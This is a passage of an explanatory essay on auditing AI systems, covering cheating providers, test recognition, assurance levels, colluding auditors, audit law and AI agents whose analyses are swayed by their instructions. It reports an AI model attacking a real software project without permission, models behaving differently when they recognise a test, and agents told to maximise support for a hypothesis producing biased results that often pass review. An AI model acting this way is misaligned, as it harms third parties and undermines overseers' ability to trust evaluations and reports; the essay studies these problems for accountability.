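3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those decisions through *private information retrieval*. She sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer combines it with the whole list of decisions, and only she can decrypt the result. The provider never learns which cases she picked.
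4. She calculates the gap from the 400 decisions.

A provider that wants to cheat now has to change decisions throughout the list. It also has to aim for a smaller gap than the tolerance allows, because the 400 chosen cases may happen to show a larger gap than the list as a whole.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect of hiding audit cases in a longer list, using a model trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers. The model had a gap of 0.028 between men and women, and the provider wanted to hide half of it. The provider had to change 38 answers in an ordinary audit of 6,750 cases, and 152 when the same number of cases was hidden in a list of 13,500. The longer list raised the probability of detection from 20 to 36 per cent, given 50 check questions that each had an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised.

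There were four times as many changes, but the list was also twice as long, so the share of changed answers only about doubled. The improvement was similar in the other tests, but it doesn't help much when one group is very small. In a dataset of social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8 per cent of the list, the probability of detection rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

Retrieving one entry from a database of 128 kibibytes, far more than 13,500 yes-or-no decisions need, takes about a millisecond, so computing time is not an obstacle. Getting cooperation is harder, because a journalist, unlike a regulator, can't order a bank to take part. The provider also sees the full list, so it could make its decisions fair only on those cases. The list therefore has to resemble the bank's real applicants, and the auditor still needs check questions to find out whether customers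 would get the recorded decisions.

### Comparing with what ordinary users get

The best check questions are ones the provider has already answered for people who are not auditors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe such answers as ideal for detecting manipulation but usually unavailable. Loan applicants do at least receive written decisions. A consumer group could collect application files and decision letters from 50 volunteers, and the regulator could include those files among her 400 questions. If the bank's system now approves several people whom it refused in March, the bank has to explain why.

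The reason may be innocent, such as an updated model or borderline decisions that change from run to run. The bank also has the volunteers' files and may recognise them, which would lower q in the formula above. If it recognises half of them, the probability of catching two changed answers falls from 22 to 12 per cent.

Large differences are easier to find. If the gap among customers had grown from 0.2 to 0.8, as in the example above, a few dozen randomly chosen applicants from each group would be enough to reveal it. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, because people who got their loan have little reason to contact a consumer group. A regulator can avoid this bias by requiring the bank to report its decisions for all applicants, but must then trust the report or check it against the letters.

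### When the model recognises a test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found evidence that models can recognise tests. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this.

The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) shows how a model's recognition that it is being tested can complicate the results. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project without permission. When the institute replayed the situation, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they had become safer or were more careful because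 they recognised the test. Recognising a test also doesn't always improve behaviour. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

The regulator's 3,000 test applications without a failure therefore establish a low failure rate only for applications that look like tests to the model. Invented applicants with round incomes and three simple debts may not look like real customers. She could instead use real files, with the applicants' consent, and submit them in the same format and through the same software as any other application.

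She could also compare failure rates on test files and ordinary files, but if failures are rare, she would need many cases. Suppose she finds three failures among 3,000 ordinary files and none among 3,000 test files. Even if the model was equally likely to fail on both kinds, all three failures would fall among the ordinary files one time in eight.

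## What changes when auditors are let inside?

An auditor who can only query a model has to trust that the provider handles her queries as it handles its customers', and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. She needs less of this trust if she can look inside the system and the company behind it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for such access. *White-box access* lets an auditor read and change a model's internals, so she can attack the model in more ways, study how it works and train it further.

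*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it gives direct evidence about the system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since a minimum may not be enough. But the paper also treats the answers an auditor gets as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too optimistic if the provider is dishonest.

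### What each kind of access adds

Access to the model's raw scores lets the regulator check whether the loan refusal was a clear decision or nearly a coin toss. If the decision is the first word the model writes, she needs only one run, instead of the many she would need with black-box access.

If an auditor has the weights, she can run the model on her own machines. The provider then never sees her questions, so it can't adjust the model's answers in response.

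An auditor with access to a model's activations can test claims about what the model infers. Suppose the bank deletes all surnames and states that its model does not use applicants' origins, but the model infers them from postcodes and transactions. The auditor could train a probe to detect the inferred origin in the activations, like the probes that predict a model's answer. She could then remove that information from the activations and see whether decisions change. Changing the postcode in an application would not isolate the effect of the inferred origin, because a postcode may affect the decision in other ways. However, a probe may miss the inferred origin or detect something that merely correlates with it.

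Some claims concern what a model could do if its safeguards failed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be unable to help, or may only have learned to refuse in training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) therefore want auditors to also test versions of the model without safeguards.

Training data and records help auditors check claims about a model's history. If a provider advertises a high score on a public test, auditors can check whether the training data contained the questions. Training records can also show whether the provider ever penalised the model's written reasoning, which auditors can't tell from the reasoning alone.

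Internal documents and staff can show whether a company follows its own rules. Release checklists and minutes let an auditor check the claim that the bank tested its software before use and acted on bad results. Interviews may reveal that practice differs from the paperwork. For example, the employee who had the applicant's file open for only forty seconds could explain that her manager expects eighty files an hour.

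Finally, access to the deployed service lets the auditor check that customers get the system she tested. She needs to see its hidden instructions, filters and tools, and the rules that send some requests to other models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about the part it covers and still mislead people about the company. For example, the provider's public model may pass while the bank uses a customised version that nobody examined. A company may also protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards.

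### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust.

| Level and typical length | What the auditor can see | What she still takes on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a few weeks | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | Now |
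| 2, months | Also raw scores, samples of logs, safety records and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving her | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, several years | All models' weights and any record or process, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, continuous | Also unannounced inspections, hardware checks and logs that reveal tampering | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound, and that no one has found an entirely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

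At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she might report that she repeated the company's own tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. Level 1 matched the best existing practice, so companies could adopt it immediately. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, whose systems are the newest and least understood. At level 2, auditors base their conclusions on direct evidence instead of the company's statements.

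They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent, so the fee is a weak argument against level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible mainly because the auditor has to know that nobody has kept anything important from her. One proposed method is *compute accounting*, which compares what a company's chips could have done with what its records say they did. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. They can run for 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the records account for 80 million. The remaining 7.6 million would be enough for

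$$7.6\times10^{6}\times 3600\times 4\times10^{14}\approx 1.1\times10^{25}$$

operations. The auditor can then rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips that year, because it would take about nine times as much. But this assumes that the records are genuine and that the company has no other chips. Compute accounting also can't detect small changes with large effects, such as someone switching off a safety feature or carrying the weights out on a USB stick.

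The other two obstacles are keeping the findings up to date and protecting secrets. The records that would prove a company's honesty often contain the information it most wants to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with both obstacles, but they were still too slow to use at scale.

### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. A few, mainly government institutes, had also seen material such as written reasoning or internal documents. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used. Most assessments covered what a model could do at one moment, and few covered how the company managed risks. Even so, testing by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed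 before release.

They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. Three of the co-authors work at METR, and several others work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they also criticise current practice in their own field, which makes their criticism more credible.

In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested protected chips that let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets. So far this has been done only with small models not in commercial use. Later, in October 2026, the institute investigated Claude Mythos 5 from outside Anthropic, but it studied how models behaved in one situation, so its findings provide little evidence of how well the company manages risks.

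### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The public can't see what the auditor sees, so it has to trust the auditor instead of the company. That trust can be misplaced. Financial auditors, for example, failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients.

Banning companies from paying more for a favourable report is not enough to make an auditor independent, because she may still hope to be hired again. In other fields, a common benchmark is that a client threatens an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of her firm's annual fees. If all clients paid the same, the firm would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 per cent limit, or seven to meet the 15 per cent limit. That is difficult when there are few leading AI developers, although the firm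 could also take on other kinds of client.

Personal ties are another problem, since many of the people who know enough to audit these companies own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't depend on the audited company.

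A regulator could choose the auditor and pay her from a levy on all developers. She would then have less reason to please the company, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

### Auditors who collude with the provider

Using several auditors reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the benefit depends on how they combine their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies auditors who each have a small set of private test cases. In the loan example, the auditors could be consumer groups that hold their members' files. Each group sends its files to the system and shares only four numbers: how many applicants it tested from each of two populations, and how many from each the system approved. Adding up these counts gives the same result that one auditor with all the files would get.

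Suppose the honest groups' combined counts match the regulator's earlier example, with 120 of 200 applicants approved in one group and 98 of 200 in the other, a gap of 11 percentage points. A consumer group that secretly works for the bank now reports 50 more applicants with foreign surnames, all approved. The gap shrinks to less than one point:

$$\frac{120}{200}-\frac{98+50}{200+50}=0.600-0.592=0.008 .$$

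The other groups can't check this report because they never see the files. In an experiment on comments about Christians and Muslims, the model labelled comments about one group as toxic 22.8 percentage points more often than comments about the other. Two dishonest auditors out of 22 were enough to make the model look fair.

Ignoring unusual reports would not solve this, because honest auditors with unusual members also send them. Biswas and colleagues instead have every auditor test a fixed number of cases in each of many rounds, and each auditor's reports are compared with her own earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same files every time, so her figures stay fairly stable. A dishonest one has to keep adjusting hers to cancel out the others, and the honest auditors then give her reports less weight. In the experiments, this reduced the error by up to 78 per cent on average, compared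 with no defence. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error can change the verdict.

The defence assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate. That is a strong assumption, because a provider that has bribed two auditors could coordinate them itself. The defence also assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' questions from those of ordinary users.

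Auditors who examine a company from the inside could publish separate conclusions instead of pooling their figures. Then a dishonest colleague can't alter an honest auditor's findings, and readers will at least see that the two disagree. This works only if each auditor has enough access to reach a conclusion alone.

### How quickly findings go stale

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing models, filters and hidden instructions. If a provider replaces its model every two months, findings about one version describe the current service for only a sixth of the year.

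They would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough. A new model or a serious incident should lead to a separate review. They want automatic monitoring of the service's behaviour.

Each finding should also state the model version and settings it applies to, and expire when these change significantly. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change has to be. If the provider published a commitment to its weights, outsiders could at least detect when the weights no longer matched it, although they might miss a changed filter or a new tool.

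### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor sees. A competitor or criminal who copied the weights could run the model, and a detailed description of its safeguards could help people get around them. Logs may contain customers' private data. The tests need protection too, because a company that knows the questions can train its model on them, and the answer key to a biology test may itself be dangerous.

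These concerns justify controlling what information leaves the company, but not refusing auditors access. The think tank interface argues that outside assessment should be the default, carried out by accredited assessors who protect commercial secrets. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. Someone auditing an AI system could likewise work on the company's premises, use its computers and take no copies away.

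Deciding what the public should get is harder. If the company alone chooses what to black out, it can remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones. Companies also have legal reasons to want a mild report. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns developers that audit findings may expose weaknesses to regulators and become evidence in lawsuits.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair and an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. They also want the full report to state what the auditor did not examine and whether the company denied her access. Publishing this information would rarely reveal a secret, and without it readers can't tell whether an auditor who reports no problems searched thoroughly.

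### What the law lets outsiders see

The strongest audit duty so far comes from Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From 2028, developers must have an independent audit every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

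The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. However, the Act doesn't limit how much of the auditor's income may come from one developer or how many years in a row she may work for it. She gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the Act doesn't mention weights or activations. She mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, including whether it follows its own framework. A developer could pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully.

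The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The report must name the people involved and describe their methods and any conflicts of interest, and it would be hard to justify removing most of that. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

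The fine for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, is at most $1 million, about the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so members of the public can't sue under it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. According to DLA Piper (2026), developers must send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of serious safety incidents. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Cooley and Latham & Watkins found that neither law requires an audit.

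In the EU, companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. The evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the models' activations, written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. As written, this access goes beyond level 1, but the code's example of enough time for most evaluations is 20 working days, about the length of a level 1 audit.

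The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The proposal from interface would have allowed only an exemption like the second.

| Rules | What the public sees | What officials receive | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Risk assessments and incident reports | No audit required |
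| Illinois | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports | Full model reports | Evaluation of models, with two exceptions |

The public summaries under the EU code describe risk assessment results and safeguards only in general terms. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* favors full publication with dangerous details removed, but describes the summaries as a clear improvement because several companies had published no safety framework.

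None of these rules would do much for the loan applicant. The Illinois Act covers catastrophic risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU code mentions discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk, but the risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. An auditor could therefore examine the provider of the bank's model thoroughly under either set of rules without looking at any loan decisions.

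## If every step is explicit, is the result objective?

Suppose the applicant complains and the bank shows her the written policy, the program that applies it, the documents the program read, and a complete log. Anyone who runs the program on the same files gets the same refusal, so the bank calls the refusal objective. Whether the bank is right depends on what it means by "objective".

A claim may be objective because it is *true to the facts*, as when her debts really do take up 46 per cent of her income. A decision may be objective because it is *free of personal influence*, such as anyone's sympathies or interests. A finding may count as objective because *observers agree* on it. And a result may be objective only in the sense that *a rule produced it*, with no room for anyone's judgment. The first sense concerns the result itself, and the other three concern how people arrived at it.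 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these product objectivity and process objectivity.

Douglas (2004), in *The irreducible complexity of objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and argues that none of them reduces to the others. Douglas adds that people who call something objective are endorsing it and urging others to do the same. This makes it easy to show that a result is objective in one sense and get credit for another. The bank has shown that a rule produced the refusal, but its customers may take this to mean that the refusal was correct and fair. A rule isn't enough for an outsider who distrusts the bank, because she wants a result that doesn't depend on who obtained it or what they wished to find.

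### Why people prefer rules to judgment

The philosopher Joseph Hanna comes close to equating objectivity with rules. In *The Scope and Limits of Scientific Objectivity*, he argues that science progresses when researchers turn subjective judgments about data and theories into decision procedures that work automatically. His model is the *effective method* of mathematics, a finite list of exact instructions that anyone can carry out without insight. For example, two pupils who follow the steps of long division will get the same answer even if neither knows why the method works.

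In the late nineteenth century, many scientists tried to remove judgment from their pictures. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace this effort through scientific atlases, the books of standard images from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what to look for. Earlier atlas makers had taken pride in choosing a typical organ or plant, but their successors came to see such choices as a temptation and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison call the new ideal *mechanical objectivity*. Machines have no theories that could bias a picture, and scientists valued this "freedom from will". Daston and Galison do not claim that the ideal succeeded. Someone still had to decide which liver to photograph and from which side, and the techniques eventually disappointed the scientists who had put their hopes in them.

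Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that people insist on impersonal rules mainly because they distrust one another. Nobody has found a formula for a perfectly just tax, yet tax codes consist of rigid rules. If the authorities just asked people to pay their fair share, people would dwell on their hardships. Expert officials might set each person's tax better than the rules do, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. American accountants met the same distrust in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders argued that company figures often mislead readers unless an expert interprets them, but regulators insisted on standard categories.

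So people may accept somewhat worse decisions if they can check them. A loan officer who knows the town might judge borrowers better than a 40 per cent limit does. She might also go easier on her friends, and a refused applicant couldn't tell. In Triple Canopy's interview *the greatest number*, Porter says that strict rules prevent special treatment and so enforce a kind of equality. This is a good argument for rules, but it is about fairness and trust, and a rule that treats everyone equally can still give everyone the wrong answer.

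### From rules to objectivity in four steps

The bank's argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can follow an explicit procedure.
2. Everyone who follows it gets the same result.
3. So the result owes nothing to any person.
4. So the result is objective.

*Objectivity (#5)*, a post on the blog Error Statistics, rejects a shorter version of the argument: if discretion makes a conclusion subjective, removing discretion must make it objective. This inference can fail at each step of the longer version.

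Step 1 assumes that the instructions settle everything, which written instructions rarely do. Suppose the applicant's 2,500 euros a month is her income after tax, and she earns 3,000 before tax. Her debt payments of 1,150 euros are 46 per cent of her income after tax but 38 per cent of her income before tax. If the bank's policy doesn't say which income the 40 per cent limit applies to, two employees could follow it exactly and reach opposite decisions.

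The bank can add a definition of income, but then it needs rules for bonuses, irregular earnings and a partner's salary. Porter describes a similar growth of rules in taxation, where accountants look for loopholes, the authorities close them with new regulations, and the accountants look for loopholes in those. He concludes that following rules is a matter of degree. Even the most mechanical methods eventually leave something to judgment. For example, randomised medical trials assign patients to treatments by chance, which prevents researchers from giving their favourite drug to the healthiest patients. But a doctor using the result still has to judge whether her patient is similar enough to those in the trial.

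A computer program is more explicit than written instructions, because it has to do something definite in every case it handles. So Step 2 usually holds as well, even for a language model in a deterministic mode, and the bank can defend the first two steps if it publishes its code and data.

The argument fails at step 3. A result that doesn't depend at all on who followed the procedure may still depend heavily on who chose it. Porter gives an example from the 1930s and 1940s, when two American agencies both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. The Army Corps of Engineers was responsible for flood control and the Bureau of Reclamation for irrigation. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits. Each agency measured these benefits by its own explicit method, and their results contradicted each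 other. The political fight lasted more than ten years.

An engineer from the Corps could have applied the Bureau's method and got the Bureau's answer, so the result depended only on who had picked the method.

The choice may be harder to see once a rule has become routine. President Nixon's administration tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic rather than depend on political bargaining. But the philosopher Julian Reiss, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that such an index makes the ethical assumption that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her. People who disagree with that assumption can't find it by checking the arithmetic.

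A separate problem with step 4 is that people can agree on a wrong result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Hasok Chang's history of early thermometers. Thermometers filled with mercury, air and water all agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, because their makers had set them that way, but they disagreed in between. Nobody could check them against the true temperature without a thermometer already known to be right. Investigators settled on air, because air thermometers agreed best with one another. That gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the most accurate one, since air thermometers that all read a degree too high at the halfway point would still agree.

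Error Statistics makes a similar objection to defining objectivity as consensus among experts. The experts may agree and still be wrong about the world, and someone has to choose them.

### A ranking that changes with its weights

A small calculation shows how much a choice of procedure can matter. Suppose the bank compares two lending systems. System A scores 90 out of 100 for predicting repayment and 60 for treating groups equally. System B scores 70 and 85. The bank gives the first criterion a weight w and the second the rest:

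$$\text{total}=w\times\text{repayment score}+(1-w)\times\text{equality score}.$$

| Weights for repayment and equality | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 81 | 74.5 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 75 | 77.5 | B |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 69 | 80.5 | B |

Anyone can repeat each line of the table, and nobody has made a mistake. But the winner changes when w passes 5/9, or about 0.56. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they favour B, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favour A.

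Even when people agree on the weights, the winner can also depend on how the scores are scaled. Some analysts first stretch each scale so that the best candidate gets 100 and the worst gets 0. System A then scores 100 and 0, and B scores 0 and 100. With weights of 0.53 and 0.47, A wins on the stretched scales by 53 to 47, while B wins on the original ones by about 77 to 76. A bank that prefers one system could try both versions and publish the one in which that system wins, with every step written down.

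### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

Analysing real data involves many more choices than setting two weights. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same football data and asked them whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine didn't.

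The estimates were *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference. They ranged from 0.89 (dark-skinned players had 11 per cent lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (almost triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. They varied partly because the analysts accounted for different factors, such as a player's position. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of these factors.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, each team commented on the others' methods without seeing their results. Teams could then change their approach, and an internal peer review followed. Their results still differed, and the analysts' prior beliefs didn't readily explain why. Results can therefore diverge widely even if nobody is pushing for a particular answer.

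Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the study's data and blamed the spread in results mainly on an unclear research question, which different teams had understood differently. Many readers had taken the study as a verdict on social science as a whole. Auspurg and Brüderl's objection is serious, because if one team estimates the effect of skin tone among players in the same position and another estimates it among all players, both may be right. A better test would fix the exact quantity every team must estimate.

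### AI analysts with instructions to find support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran such a test with AI agents in place of human teams. They used the football data, data from a trial of whether AI tools make programmers slower, and American election surveys. With the surveys, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news show a closer link between their political label and their policy views. For each dataset, the researchers specified the quantity to estimate. The agents chose how to clean the data, which other factors to include and which statistical model to fit, and then stated whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

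The researchers used four models from Anthropic and Alibaba and gave each agent one of five sets of instructions. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the most favourable analysis it could still defend. The fifth added that the agent's main goal was to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, no matter how.

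An AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run and looked for invented results, wrong quantities and unsuitable methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the most extreme instructions, compared with 21 to 23 per cent of those with the three mildest. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the analysts, and it rejected 18 per cent of that model's runs and 48 per cent of those by one of the Alibaba models. The gap may reflect better work by Claude, an AI judge's bias towards its own output, or both.

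The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most extreme instructions by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it.

Agents predictably find support for a hypothesis when someone orders them to. More worryingly, 43 per cent of the runs with the most extreme instructions passed an auditor that could read the whole transcript, and someone who reads only the final report has much less to go on. By contrast, describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. That fits the football study, where the analysts' prior beliefs explained little.

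### Opposite beliefs, the same data

A second experiment found that beliefs can matter much more. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) started from an earlier study in which human teams analysed surveys about immigration and the welfare state. Among the 42 teams they compared, those that said they favoured immigration tended to find that it increases support for welfare programmes, and those that said they opposed it tended to find the reverse. The two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 2.8 points for each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

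Miao and colleagues gave AI agents the same surveys, which cover about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016. Half the agents received a paragraph describing them as scientists who want much tougher immigration laws, and the other half received the opposite. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and the system logged the code, the results and the agent's reasons. The agent then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding and wrote a short program that reproduces it.

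The two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 points on average, about 72 per cent of the gap between the human teams. Miao and colleagues found the same pattern on three other questions, about coffee and health; social media and teenagers' mental health; and gut bacteria and body weight. Each of the four questions had 20 agents on each side, for 160 reports in all.

The researchers also reassigned the immigration figures at random among the combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points. Because there was no real effect to find, this difference must have come from the agents' choices.

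The bank's argument fails here even though its first two steps hold. Anyone can run an agent's final program and get the same number, and every earlier step is in the log. But the number still depends on what the agent believed before it saw the data.

Most of the reports also looked sound. Another AI agent first repaired faulty statistical methods. A model from a different company then read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, and looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86 per cent, and the pass rates of the two sides did not differ significantly. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics made the same check on 40 of the reports, without knowing that an AI had done the work. A majority of them passed 31, or 78 per cent.

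With only 40 reports, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 88 per cent. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of the 40. So a pass from one reviewer is fairly weak evidence that an analysis is sound, and it can't show whether the agent tried 99 other analyses.

The logs show that the two sides' average results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap widened in later rounds as each agent saw its results and decided what to try next, and widened again when each agent picked one model to report. In one case, two agents on opposite sides got almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding. The pro-immigration agent said that countries differ in many other ways and that the model needed to account for this. That criticism is fair, but an even-handed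 analyst would have made it whether the estimate was negative or positive.

Beliefs mattered much more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. The two experiments used different AI models, but the difference in task probably explains more. Miao and colleagues required each agent to try 100 statistical models and choose one, and reminded it of its perspective at the start of every round. Their prompt also mentioned that different control variables can change the sign of the result. These instructions made it easy for a belief to influence the outcome. Someone with a strong opinion might realistically use an AI agent this way, since each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

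### Fixing the analysis in advance

The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, so that they cannot choose the analysis by its result. Some journals decide from the plan alone whether to publish a study.

The plan has to be detailed. In another version of their experiment, Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the same immigration measure on the same combined score of support for welfare. A similar gap between the two sides remained, because the agents could still choose the countries, the years, the control variables and the type of model.

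A fuller specification can work much better. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the 29 teams in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one. For this analysis, at least, the choices the team had left undocumented hardly affected the result. Anyone who doubts a published finding could run the same test on it.

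Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. The immigration surveys are already available to researchers, so someone could have an agent try 100 models for $1.68, pick the one she likes and then register it as her plan. An outsider checking the record would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, whoever holds the data could release them only after registration, or withhold part of them for a final test.

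Even when a plan is chosen honestly, the result depends on which plan was chosen. If the bank commits to weights of 0.7 and 0.3 before it sees any scores, nobody can accuse it of rigging the comparison in favour of System A, but someone who would have chosen 0.3 and 0.7 still gets the opposite ranking.

### Reporting all reasonable analyses

Researchers can instead run every analysis they consider reasonable and publish the whole range of results, an approach called *multiverse analysis*. People used to have to list the alternatives by hand, so few did it thoroughly. Bertran and colleagues want every AI-generated analysis to come with such a range, and with the exact prompts, which they consider as important as the code and data.

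Miao and colleagues built a multiverse for the immigration question from the logs of 60 agents, 20 on each side and 20 with no stated opinion. The agents fitted more than 6,000 models, of which 4,392 remained after basic quality checks and the AI review. The results ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, and 71 per cent were below zero. In the median result, a one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population went with a 0.17-point fall in support for welfare.

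How the agents measured immigration affected their results more than any other choice. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that used the number arriving more often gave positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often than their opponents did. Knowing this, readers can debate which measure suits the question better, which is more useful than debating which side's analyst to believe.

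But someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and a biased researcher could leave out the inconvenient ones. The 71 per cent also depends on how many variations of each kind the agents happened to try, so it can't be read as a vote. If they had tried more models with arrivals, the share of negative results would probably have been lower, even with the same data.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

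Miao and colleagues use the multiverse to test individual claims. Statisticians normally report a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It keeps the analysis fixed and imagines different data. The *m-value* keeps the data fixed and imagines different analyses. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, and t is the result someone reported, then

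$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t),\ \Pr(T\ge t)\}.$$

Suppose 1,000 acceptable analyses exist and 15 of them give a result at least as high as the reported one. The m-value is then 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. A result picked at random would have an m-value below 0.05 only 5 per cent of the time, so a low m-value suggests that someone may have picked the result for its size.

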